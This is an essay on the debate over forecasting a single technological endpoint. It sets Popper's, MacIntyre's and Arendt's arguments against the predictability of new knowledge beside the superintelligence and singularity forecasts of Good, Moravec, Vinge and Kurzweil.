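# Open-ended versus predicted futures: the objection to forecasting a single technological endpoint

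## What the objection to predicted futures says

Many people who write about the long-range future of technology predict that it is heading for a single describable state, such as one where machines have overtaken human intelligence, or where humans have become, or given way to, something no longer human. Such a prediction is an endpoint forecast. Since the 1950s, philosophers, historians and critics of technology have objected to endpoint forecasts, and the forecasters have answered them. Many of the objectors instead recommend generic historical reasoning, which means inferring what new technology will do from how technological change has usually gone, without saying which technology comes next or where change ends.

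### A forecast and a generalisation

"Humans will merge with superintelligent machines by about 2045" is a forecast, while "new tools will change what people can do in ways their makers did not intend, and the changes will have drawbacks" is a generalisation.

The forecast comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that nanotechnology will connect human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving people millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs the arithmetic behind his date of 2045. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, and he expects a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it buys 10³⁵ computations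 per second, a billion times the human total. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, gave the same multiple for 2045.

The philosopher Don Ihde gives more everyday examples of the generalisation in *H-: Of Which Human Are We Post?* (2008). He notes that an artificial hip or knee works better than the damaged joint, but it wears out after seven years or more, and each replacement leaves the patient with less bone.

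Kurzweil's forecast will be wrong if nobody has merged with technology by 2050. If it is right, it is very useful to anyone now planning a pension system or a medical school. The generalisation is almost impossible to disprove, since any tool with a drawback supports it, and this makes it less useful. A city planner who held it in 1900 would have expected some trouble from the motor car, but would have had no particular reason to think of smog or suburbs.

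The two are also compatible. If people do merge with machines in 2045, they will presumably lose something in the process, and the result will surprise the designers. Pickering (2008) makes roughly this point about moving a human mind into a computer in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*: even people who wanted to preserve the self unchanged would end up with a self they had not expected. So the history of tools does not refute the forecast of a merger. The critics need to argue instead that people who forecast endpoints make mistakes that people who stick to the generalisation avoid.

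### The vocabulary

*Superintelligence* means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. A system that outdid the best physicists, engineers, negotiators and novelists at their own work would qualify, but a program that could only beat everyone at chess would not. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described nearly the same thing, which he called an "ultraintelligent machine" (quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*). Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

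The *singularity* is a supposed point at which self-improving intelligence changes the world faster than humans can follow or predict. In 2005 Kurzweil explained the word with the example of a machine that redesigns itself in ever shorter cycles until no unaided human can keep up, but in his 2024 book he uses it to mean the merger of humans with AI. In the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 version, which Daniel S. Smith quotes in a Times of Israel blog post, superhuman intelligence arrives and the human era ends shortly afterwards. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders believe the turning point has already come. Marcus complains that the executives who talk this way have never defined the term. A merger and the end of the human era are different endpoints, so nobody can score a forecast of "the singularity" without knowing which one the forecaster meant.

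A *posthuman* is a being that is descended from humans, biologically or technically, but is no longer human, such as a mind copied from a brain and running on a computer. But many scholars use "posthumanism" to mean something else. Pickering uses it to mean that human minds have always been entangled with the material world, and describes this as more or less the inverse of the idea that minds could leave their bodies behind.

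Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to go beyond present human limits. A typical project is cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies for possible revival, and Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces much of the movement's early membership to it. In *True Transhumanism*, More (2009), a philosopher who heads a strand of the movement, defines it by the beliefs that technology could fundamentally improve the human condition and that it should. Neither belief forecasts an endpoint. A person may want a much longer life without predicting that anyone will get one, or may predict superintelligence and dread it.

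A *prosthesis*, in the wide sense, is any tool, technique or practice that becomes part of how people perceive, think or act. Artificial legs and writing are both examples. The rhetorician Dale Carrico holds that "all culture is prosthetic", including clothes, language and even posture (Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*). Ihde adds cooking, a kind of digestion outside the body that may have allowed humans to evolve smaller teeth.

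Critics like the wide sense because it makes "merging with technology" sound like something that began with the first hearth and has no special date in the future. But Farman reports that transhumanists also use this continuity, to argue that nobody can coherently accept hearing aids and reject neural implants.

### Four claims in one objection

Critics of endpoint forecasts tend to make four claims together, though each needs separate evidence. They claim that nobody can predict endpoints, that pictures of endpoints are parochial, that believing in them closes off other futures, and that generic historical reasoning avoids all these faults.

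The claim that technology's future is unpredictable is based on open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing novelties nobody could have listed in advance. If technology develops this way, a forecaster is choosing from a list that leaves out most of the possible outcomes.

Kurzweil accepts part of this objection. He says nobody can predict which project, company or technical standard will succeed, just as nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas. But physicists predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well, and he thinks the overall power of information technology is predictable in the same way. He is defending a coarse-grained forecast, which covers a broad feature of the future and leaves open the details and the route.

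The analogy works well for the price of computing, which combines the results of many separate efforts, much as temperature reflects the average motion of many molecules. It is weaker for the merger, because a merger is not an average, and because someone could reliably predict the price of computing in 2045 without knowing what people will do with the computers.

The relevant evidence is the record of old forecasts, sorted by how detailed they were. Someone other than the forecaster should score them. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. The scores also need a sensible baseline, since a forecaster who picks the right outcome from hundreds of possibilities a third of the time has done well.

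**Parochialism** is the mistake of treating the concerns and concepts of one's own time and group as features of the future. Pickering finds it in the hope of uploading minds, which treats conscious reason as the essence of a human being. He regards that idea as an invention of the Enlightenment. Comparing forecasts from different periods and cultures would test the charge. The critics have a case if forecasts change with the forecasters' surroundings while the technical evidence stays the same, but a much weaker one if people with quite different concerns independently arrive at the same forecast.

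**Foreclosure.** This objection is that treating one future as settled leads people to consider and attempt fewer things. Carrico contrasts "The Future", a single projected destination, with "futurity", the openness of a present shared by many people with different stakes. Elon Musk gave a recent example of the reasoning Carrico objects to. According to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that superintelligent AI is now inevitable, so there is no point in trying to stop or slow it.

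That is one man's inference, and it does not establish that anyone gave up on anything. Marcus, for one, insists that people could still shut the systems off if they wanted to. To show foreclosure, a critic would need evidence of what people did, such as research budgets, abandoned bills and career choices. Ideally, the critic would also compare people who had absorbed the forecast with similar people who had not.

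The claim that historical reasoning is superior gets the least scrutiny, perhaps because it sounds modest. It could be tested by asking forecasters who reason from history and forecasters who don't the same questions, before anyone knows the answers, and scoring the results. Historical reasoning could also be parochial, since a generation worried about side effects will find them all over the past. And it could lead people to rule out possibilities too early, because those who are sure that technology always arrives gradually may not prepare for one that doesn't.

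Any one of the four can hold while the other three fail. Some cases, partly invented, make this easier to see.

- *Only parochialism.* Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines with wings modelled on birds. As Ihde recounts, powered flight came in 1903 with fixed wings, an engine and a propeller. The picture was parochial, but the destination was right, and the drawings did not stop anyone from trying another design. Meanwhile someone in 1890 who reasoned from centuries of failed attempts might well have advised giving up.
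- *Only foreclosure.* Geologists correctly tell a mining town that the ore will run out in ten years. Nothing about the forecast is parochial. The residents stop investing in the town altogether, including in businesses that never depended on the mine. The history of other mining towns would have discouraged them just as much.
- *Only unpredictability.* A panel drawn from many cultures writes a description of the year 3000 and locks it in a drawer. It is almost certainly wrong, though it reflects no single group's worries and affects nobody. A historian does no better by generalising from one country's industrial century, which is parochial in its own way.
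- *Only the claim for historical reasoning.* Suppose endpoint forecasts turn out to be accurate, broad-minded and harmless. A careful historian could still reason without any of the faults. There would just be no reason to prefer the historian.

The last case shows that the claim about historical reasoning is ambiguous. It could mean only that historical reasoning is free of the faults, which doesn't depend on the other charges. Critics usually want to claim that historical reasoning is better than endpoint forecasting, which requires at least one of the other charges to be true, because otherwise there is nothing to improve on.

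It also follows that evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the next. A long list of failed predictions supports unpredictability but not foreclosure. Proving that a forecast narrowed people's efforts does not show that the forecast was false. If it was true, some of the abandoned efforts may have been hopeless anyway.

### Predictions, scenarios, goals and warnings

How much of this applies to a given piece of writing depends on what its author was doing.

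A prediction is a statement that something will happen, and it turns out to be true or false. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). He has also proposed testing for it by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. The charge of unpredictability applies fully to statements like this, which have a time window and a test.

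A scenario is a story of one possible future, not necessarily the one its author thinks most likely. *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress published in 2025, is the best-known recent case. Pointing out that events went differently is a weak criticism of a scenario unless the author also called it probable. Parochialism and foreclosure are more serious worries, because a vivid story can draw attention away from futures that nobody has written about. The defence of scenarios is that people prepare better when they have thought through several possibilities, which More gives as the real purpose of thinking about the future. This is a decent reason to write several scenarios but a poor reason to write only one.

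More describes transhumanism as an attempt to shape better futures and denies that it predicts specific ones. If so, a list of failed predictions doesn't count against it, because goals cannot be false. But goals can be unattainable, bad, or good for some people at others' expense, and they can be as parochial as beliefs. Carrico's questions about whom enhancement is for, at what cost, and in the service of which values would therefore still apply. Whether transhumanists really confine themselves to goals is disputed. Farman describes proponents who think a technologically enhanced successor to humanity *will* emerge, through an acceleration they regard as inevitable.

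Warnings are hard to judge as predictions because the people who make them hope to be wrong. A warning is a prediction of what will happen unless people act. If they act and the disaster doesn't happen, a scorer who looks only at outcomes will record a miss. The charge that predictions foreclose other futures also fits warnings poorly, since a person who warns is asking others to choose differently. It can still apply when attention to one danger leaves none for others.

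Authors mix these freely, often on one page. In his 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045, looks forward to much longer lives, and warns that a terrorist could engineer a deadly virus, for which he wants a rapid-response programme. When the imagined questioner suggests not pursuing such technology at all, he replies that it is a little late for that. His main reason is that a ban would drive the research underground, where responsible scientists could not easily get the tools for defence. A critic of foreclosure should address that reply and the reasons for it separately from the 2045 date.

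## Arguments that new knowledge cannot be foretold, 1950–1981

In comparing technology to a gas, Kurzweil assumes that science can predict where technology as a whole is going. Half a century earlier, the philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that it can't. The argument appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book based on articles from the 1940s. By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns that people can discover and use to predict what comes next. His main target was Marxism, with its fixed sequence from feudalism through capitalism to communism. But the argument is about the growth of knowledge, so it applies at least as directly to technology.

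### Popper's five steps

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the proof in order:

1. Growing human knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works like theoretical physics.
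5. So historicism, which depends on such a theory, collapses.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who reasoned that population growth and finite resources would lead to mass starvation. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he could not account for what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

The first premise is hard to deny, but step 3 is broader than Popper intended. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, includes his qualification that the proof applies to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. A demographer who forecasts the number of seventy-year-olds in 2045 is counting people who have already been born, so only a catastrophe or a medical revolution would upset the figure. A forecast of the leading technology of 2045 is much less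 secure because it depends almost entirely on new knowledge.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Popper's short defence is that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow. The blog post applies this to the internet. If somebody in 1957 had clearly understood how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper found this defence convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. The proof he had in mind goes back to two papers he published in 1950 on indeterminism in physics.

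### Predictors that cannot predict themselves

The papers concern a predictor, such as a scientist or a calculating machine, that belongs to the world it predicts. Popper held that no such predictor can work out its own future results by scientific methods.

Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. He reached this by extending an argument about a single computer to societies of scientists who exchange results. Suppose a computer will print the answer to a hard problem at noon, and at eleven it starts calculating what it will print. It has to go through the steps that lead to the answer, and it also has to calculate the effects of making the prediction. It therefore finishes at noon or later, when there is nothing left to predict. If it finished at half past eleven, it would already have the answer then, and the original description of the computer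 would be wrong.

Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, reports that Popper saw two obstacles to self-prediction, one physical and one logical. He derived the logical one from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Takács also describes a simpler puzzle, adapted from Holton. A superintelligent predictor faces a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. It knows every law of nature and every detail of the box, and it has unlimited computing power. At 11:59 it must press a button if it expects blue and leave the button alone if it expects red. But a circuit in the box, the "Negator", detects whether the button was pressed and lights the bulb the predictor did not choose, so the prediction is always wrong, even in a fully deterministic universe.

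Philosophers disagree about why the prediction fails. Rummens and Cuypers (2010), in Takács's summary, attribute the failure to the predictor's situation, because it is inside the world and has to reveal its answer to a system that will contradict it. On their account, an observer outside the universe could get the answer right. Gijsbers (2023) thinks the obstacle is purely logical and connects it with Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Takács agrees with Gijsbers. The dispute makes little difference to technology forecasters, who are all inside the universe. A forecaster can avoid being contradicted by the Negator by keeping the forecast secret, but secrecy would not help the computer that is trying to get its noon answer early.

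There may be Negators in history. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and change their practices to avoid a revolution. He offers this as an irony and gives no evidence that they did so, but the mechanism is plausible because a published forecast adds to what people know and can act on.

The formal result is sound within its scope. The biologist John Maynard Smith discussed it in *The Open Universe*, a London Review of Books review of the 1982 book in which Popper developed the argument at length. He agreed that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty, but rejected Popper's use of the point to explain human freedom, because he saw no reason to think that feelings act on neurons apart from the brain events that embody them.

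The words "with certainty" limit Popper's claim to complete and exact self-prediction, which Kurzweil, for one, never offered. The computer cannot predict at eleven what number it will print, but it can predict that it will print a number, and perhaps that the number will be positive. A society might foresee a good deal about its future knowledge in similarly general terms.

### Objections to the second premise

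Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* contains the blunter objection that the second premise is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean whatever people will know later and do not know now, so nobody can have any of it today. Someone could still correctly predict what scientists will accept in 2050, but that prediction wouldn't count as future knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that the exam has any such questions.

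This seems correct, so logic alone does not establish Popper's conclusion. But according to the same article, the past is full of discoveries nobody expected, and the future very probably will be too. Popper can therefore replace his proof with a well-supported generalisation and keep most of what he wanted.

The article's second, stronger objection is that people may know some things about the future even if surprising discoveries lie ahead, and that the end of capitalism could be one of them. Popper could naturally reply that any unknown discovery might be the one that saves capitalism. A forecaster then has to show that the predicted outcome doesn't depend much on which discoveries are made. This is sometimes possible. Someone in 1900 who predicted fewer deaths from infection could have pointed to sewers, vaccines and cleaner surgery. New drugs would have reduced deaths further, but the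 forecast didn't depend on them. Later forecasters of superintelligence defended coarse-grained forecasts in this way.

Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher in the Marxist tradition that Popper was attacking, disputed the link between knowledge and history. *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (Marcuse, 1959) argues that scientific knowledge changes history only after a society accepts it, and that a society accepts what fits its needs and capabilities. Marcuse held that those needs appear as visible tendencies, which a historian can project forward. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven spinning ball in the first century, and nobody built an industry on it, which supports Marcuse's view of which ideas spread and when. But he doesn't account for discoveries that create the need they go on to meet, and he concedes that historical prediction is never more than the projection of tendencies.

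### Prediction and prophecy

Popper accepted forecasting in principle. In a 1948 lecture he distinguished conditional predictions, which he considered the normal business of science, from unconditional prophecies about history. A physicist can predict that a boiler will explode under certain conditions, and an economist can predict that shortages, price controls and weak enforcement will together produce a black market. If the conditions hold, an unconditional prediction follows, as when a doctor diagnoses scarlet fever and expects a rash.

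Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, centuries ahead, and historicists often cite this as evidence that history can be predicted too. Popper replied that eclipse predictions work because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and few other systems are. Modern society keeps changing, partly because of scientific discoveries, and its most striking developments do not repeat.

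Popper used "technological prediction" to mean a statement of how to get a result people want, not a forecast of new technology. His example was that a shelter must have supports on a particular side to survive a typhoon, whereas he classed an announcement that a typhoon is coming as prophecy, however well founded. He thought social science should mostly produce technological predictions, along with warnings about side effects. He illustrated such effects with a man who urgently wants to buy a house in some district and pushes up prices there simply by appearing as a buyer.

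*Theories of Industrial Society* (1971) applied this criticism to contemporary American social scientists, including the futurologists Daniel Bell, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It also criticised Clark Kerr, who believed that history favoured a liberal, pluralist form of industrial society. In 1962 Kerr and his colleagues had dismissed syndicalism, the idea that workers should run industry through their unions, as having almost disappeared. A few years later Kerr called it the essential challenge to the existing order, without mentioning the earlier verdict. The case shows how easily a forecaster can revise a large historical forecast without anyone recording the error, though it shows nothing about whether such forecasts are logically possible.

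Popper's distinction between trends and laws also weakens the case of critics who argue against forecasts from history. He insisted that a trend is not a law, and that one which has lasted for centuries can end within a decade if the conditions behind it change. That is a reason to doubt any extrapolation of computing prices to 2045, and an equally good reason to doubt that the next technology will behave as earlier ones did, which is the assumption behind generic historical reasoning. Popper's own first premise is a generalisation about history, and his argument depends on its continuing to hold. A critic who follows him consistently can draw conditional lessons from the past, like the one about black markets, but cannot assume that the future will resemble it overall.

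Many historians went further and stopped discussing the future. Simon (2018), in *History Begins in the Future*, counts Popper's attack among the post-war criticisms that led them to do so, and he thinks they were mistaken. He argues that to say something has a history is to say that it changes, and that the idea of change requires a future unlike the past. He does not think anyone can know that future. But if he is right, critics who reason only from history also have some picture of the future, and it is fair to ask them what it is.

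### MacIntyre's wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre began his career as a Marxist and later rejected Marxism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. He had therefore already rejected a theory that predicted how history would end when he wrote his best-known book, *After Virtue* (1981), which names four permanent sources of unpredictability in human affairs.

The first is radical conceptual innovation. He takes from Popper the argument that a person cannot predict a new concept in detail without already having it, and he illustrates this with a conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When the other asks what a wheel is, the first describes the rim, the spokes, the hub and the axle. That description is itself the invention of the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it later.

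MacIntyre's second source is people's own undecided choices. A woman who has not yet chosen between two jobs cannot predict which she will take, because settling on a prediction would be making the choice. An observer might predict her choice, but the observer has undecided choices too, and some of them may affect her. The third source is that social life resembles a game in which each player tries to guess the others' moves while hiding their own, except that real people play several games at once and nobody has a full list of the players. The last source is accident, such as the death of William III of England after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

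Morrison (1972) replied to an earlier version of MacIntyre's argument in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*. She rejected his position, writing that if he were correct there could never be any social science. Her objection applies less to *After Virtue*, where MacIntyre accepts that timetables, statistical regularities and the laws of nature make much of social life predictable, and claims only that some of it will always be unpredictable.

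The wheel argument works because the prediction contains the word "wheel". The same Stone Age speaker could have predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Mises Wire mentions that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make one. The Human Genome Project is a stronger case. Its planners correctly predicted in 1990 that scientists would know the sequence of human DNA within about fifteen years, although nobody could have stated the sequence in advance.

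People can sometimes predict that something will be discovered, provided they can describe what it will do or which question it will answer, but they cannot predict the content of the discovery. This limit does not rule out the forecast of superintelligence, because the definition describes what the system would do and not how it would work. It does not make the forecast true either, since a perpetual motion machine can also be described clearly by what it would do, and it is impossible to build.

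MacIntyre's argument is more damaging to predictions about consequences. Somebody who foresaw television in 1900 had very little basis for predicting televised election debates. The argument is also a serious problem for any attempt to list all future inventions. In 1700 nobody could have asked for a faster way to sequence genes, because nobody had the concept of a gene. Some future inventions will meet needs that nobody can yet state, an idea central to later, more formal accounts of open-endedness. One of those inventions could arrive before the predicted endpoint and change the direction of later technology.

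### Arendt on action and birth

The political theorist Hannah Arendt starts from what people can do, rather than from what they cannot yet know, as Popper and MacIntyre do. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) criticizes the "scientifically minded brain trusters" who advised governments on nuclear strategy. Her first complaint is that they introduce a hypothesis about the future, with or without alternatives, then treat it as a fact a few paragraphs later and derive further "non-facts" from it, until everyone has forgotten that the whole thing was speculation. She thought such theories were dangerous because they are consistent and begin from real trends, so they dull people's common sense.

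Arendt argues that predictions only project processes already under way. They describe what is likely to happen "if men do not act and if nothing unexpected happens". But people do act, and each action breaks the pattern that the prediction relied on. Arendt traces the ability to act to natality, the fact that every human being enters the world by birth, as a newcomer. Because each person is a beginning, people can begin things, including enterprises that would never have occurred to them alone. Carrico later drew on this idea for his contrast between futurity and "The Future".

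Arendt's claim that routine can't be used to predict events is true by definition, because she defines events as occurrences that interrupt routine. The definition doesn't establish how often such interruptions happen or how large they are. She also treats trends as what remains when nobody acts, but many trends consist of actions. Computing became cheaper because thousands of engineers kept starting new projects, and the trend would have ended if they had stopped.

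Arendt does not keep to her own rule either. The book opens by observing that the twentieth century has become, as Lenin predicted, a century of wars and revolutions. His forecast was correct, though rather coarse. A few pages after her attack on the strategists, she treats a guess as a fact, the very process she had described. She lists among the things "we know" that robot soldiers will make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. The claim came from a 1968 essay called "Robots on the March" and has proved wrong, since armies still recruit people.

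Her argument is strongest where the outcome depends on a decision that a few people could make differently. For example, a government can cancel a weapons programme even when every trend suggests it will continue. The argument is much weaker where many separate people are working towards the same outcome, because one person's fresh start can easily have little effect.

### The singularity between prediction and prophecy

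In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Mark Silcox applies Popper's distinction between technological prediction and prophecy to the singularity. He observes that many writers present the singularity both as the inevitable result of progress in computing and as the natural outcome of patterns in human knowledge, or in history itself. Popper attacked claims of the second kind. But people also think of the singularity as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. Silcox concludes that speculation about its likelihood falls on the border between prediction and prophecy.

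I. J. Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine illustrates the difference between conditional prediction and prophecy. The argument is conditional on engineers building such a machine, and people can dispute it on technical grounds. The claim that engineers will build one by 2045, because knowledge has always been heading that way, is prophecy. Believers in Vinge's version largely agree with Popper about what would happen after such a machine was built, since they too say that nobody can foresee what a superior intelligence would come to know.

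In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, a 2017 blog post about Kurzweil, Perone objects that futurists give their predictions scientific status by treating exponential growth as a law of development, as the historicists did with their laws of history. He says explicitly that he is not criticising the predictions themselves. A futurist could avoid this objection by dropping the claim to science. McDonough argues that the German writer Oswald Spengler avoids Popper's criticism in this way, because Spengler relied on a feeling for the destiny of civilisations and not on scientific laws. But a reader who doesn't share that feeling has no reason to accept the forecast.

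Silcox argues that trying to imagine life alongside vastly more intelligent machines calls for stronger doubts than Popper allowed about whether humans can understand their own history. He draws on Iain M. Banks's novels, which depict such a life, and on Bruce Sterling's story "The Beautiful and the Sublime". Fiction is reasonable evidence for his argument because it shows the limits of what a careful writer can imagine, but it is not evidence about whether such machines will exist.

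## Forecasts of superintelligence and a posthuman state, 1965–2009

I. J. Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts of superintelligence. Each gave dates and reasons, though the reasons don't always support the dates. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended long-range prediction with an argument that doesn't depend on dates.

### Good's lizard

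Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" has an earlier and more detailed version. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, began with evolution. Human babies are the product of billions of years of it, but their ancestors had a human form for only about the last million. Good concluded that the early part was the hard part, and that engineers mainly needed to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The rest would follow:

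1. Engineers who can build the lizard can probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense.
2. For a small percentage more, they can build a baby Newton, or better.
3. They educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.
4. The new machines take on the hardest problems, and science advances faster than any science ever has.

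The first two steps use evolutionary time to measure engineering difficulty, which is unreliable because much of that time may have gone into things an engineer can skip, such as digestion. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, describes a more general problem with the last two steps. Designers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Suppose each machine works 10 percent faster than its predecessor, but the next improvement takes twice as much work. Each generation then takes almost twice as long as the one before, and progress slows down. An intelligence explosion requires the machines' ability to grow faster than the difficulty of improving them.

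Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but he didn't derive the date from anything. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. He also considered that machines might reach a ceiling and produce only uninspired work, in which case the explosion would have to come from specially bred men and women. He thought a ceiling was unlikely.

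Some of the 1962 paper is plainly a product of its year. Good expected that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. The argument about the lizard doesn't depend on this parochial prediction. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) was more careful about what would come later. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of the 2020s. But he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

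### Moravec's price curve

Moravec replaced Good's guess with a calculation. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, compared the retina of the eye with computer programs that do a similar job:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, ten times a second. Each one reports on a feature such as a spot, a line or a movement in one patch of the image.
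2. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out one such signal, so the retina does the work of about a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.
4. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. The fastest supercomputer was 10,000 times too slow, so supercomputers would match the brain in a little over twenty years. A desktop computer was a million times too slow, which meant forty.

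The third step is the least precise. If Moravec had used the neuron count, his estimate would have been ten times lower, and if he had used volume, ten times higher. But when costs fall a thousandfold in twenty years, a factor of ten moves the date by only about seven years. Forecasting from an exponential trend is attractive because even a large error in the target changes the date only slightly, as long as the trend continues.

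Moravec expected human-level machines to soon become superhuman. He did not want to spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk, so he proposed that people move their minds into computers. In his description, a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates that layer. The patient presses a button to let the program take over from the tissue. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty.

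The patient can now think a thousand times faster, make copies of themselves, and swap memories with other people until "life, death, and identity" lose their present meaning. Moravec's forecast ends with all life in the solar system merged into one civilisation, which spreads outward and turns nonliving matter into mind.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec says readers may treat the surgery as a thought experiment, but he considers it a real and highly desirable possibility. He argues that the patient survives it because a person is a pattern that can move to new material, just as a sentence stays the same when someone retypes it.

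However, nobody can date the surgery from the price of computing, because the surgeon also needs a thorough understanding of how brains are organised, and Moravec had no curve for that. His dates are for hardware, and his figures give less support to predictions that go further beyond it.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, answered the objection that the trend behind the hardware dates might stop. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles arguing that progress was nearly over because chips would overheat, stray atoms would spoil the components, and the wires would interfere with each other. Within a few years engineers had solved these problems with shorter-wavelength light, lower voltages and better insulators, and progress sped up. When similar articles appeared in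 1996, Moravec expected the industry to solve the new problems too.

This forecast was broad, but Moravec also named a technique. He thought that within about ten years, chips would probably contain a growing number of components based on quantum interference. Manufacturers instead kept shrinking and reshaping ordinary transistors, but computing kept getting cheaper, as he had forecast.

### Vinge's wall

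Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might appear. Engineers might build superhuman computers, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman by linking themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and because hardware had improved steadily for decades, Vinge concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

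He expected an enormous change by analogy with humans' advantage over other animals. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can imagine what would happen if they tried something, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. He thought nobody could prevent this if it was possible, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, and a country that banned one would only ensure that someone else got it first.

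Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong, which few forecasters of a single endpoint have done. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which could leave the computers of 1993 ten billion times too weak to match a human brain. Then hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and superintelligence would never emerge.

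The difficulty is that Vinge says we cannot foresee what comes after the singularity. He calls it "a point where our models must be discarded", and says that science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Someone can consistently predict when that point will arrive without predicting what follows it.

But Vinge does describe what lies beyond the wall. He says the new minds will communicate much faster than speech allows, and that people will be able to copy and merge parts of their selves. He also says the world will be too strange for existing ideas of good and evil, though some ethics will still apply. His claim that the human era will end is also about what happens beyond the wall, so it fails too if all present models fail there.

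The most charitable reading is that the wall hides the details of the future but not its broad features. A mind that runs as software can be copied, whatever it turns out to want, so Vinge can predict copying without predicting motives. This would make him another coarse-grained forecaster, and his talk of discarding all models an exaggeration. The exaggeration matters because he also hopes that people can steer the outcome. He compares humanity to someone starting an avalanche who can choose where to push, but that choice requires some idea of where the snow will go. Vinge concedes that the right nudge may not be clear. The philosopher David Roden later built a theory on Vinge's claim of unpredictability.

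### Kurzweil's exponentials and the moving date

Kurzweil extended Moravec's method from computers to technology as a whole. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as Bostrom summarises it, he plotted progress in computing, communications, biotechnology and other fields, and found that each grew exponentially, typically doubling every couple of years. He called this pattern the law of accelerating returns and extrapolated it to reach his date of 2045. Kurzweil expected steady acceleration rather than the sudden runaway Vinge had imagined.

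Bostrom makes three criticisms of Kurzweil's forecast. First, the trends may not last another forty years. Second, technology may not have been accelerating at all, since the historian Vaclav Smil considers the 1880s the most inventive decade in history. Third, Kurzweil chose fast-moving fields. The world economy, whose growth reflects every useful innovation weighted by its importance, doubles only about every twenty years.

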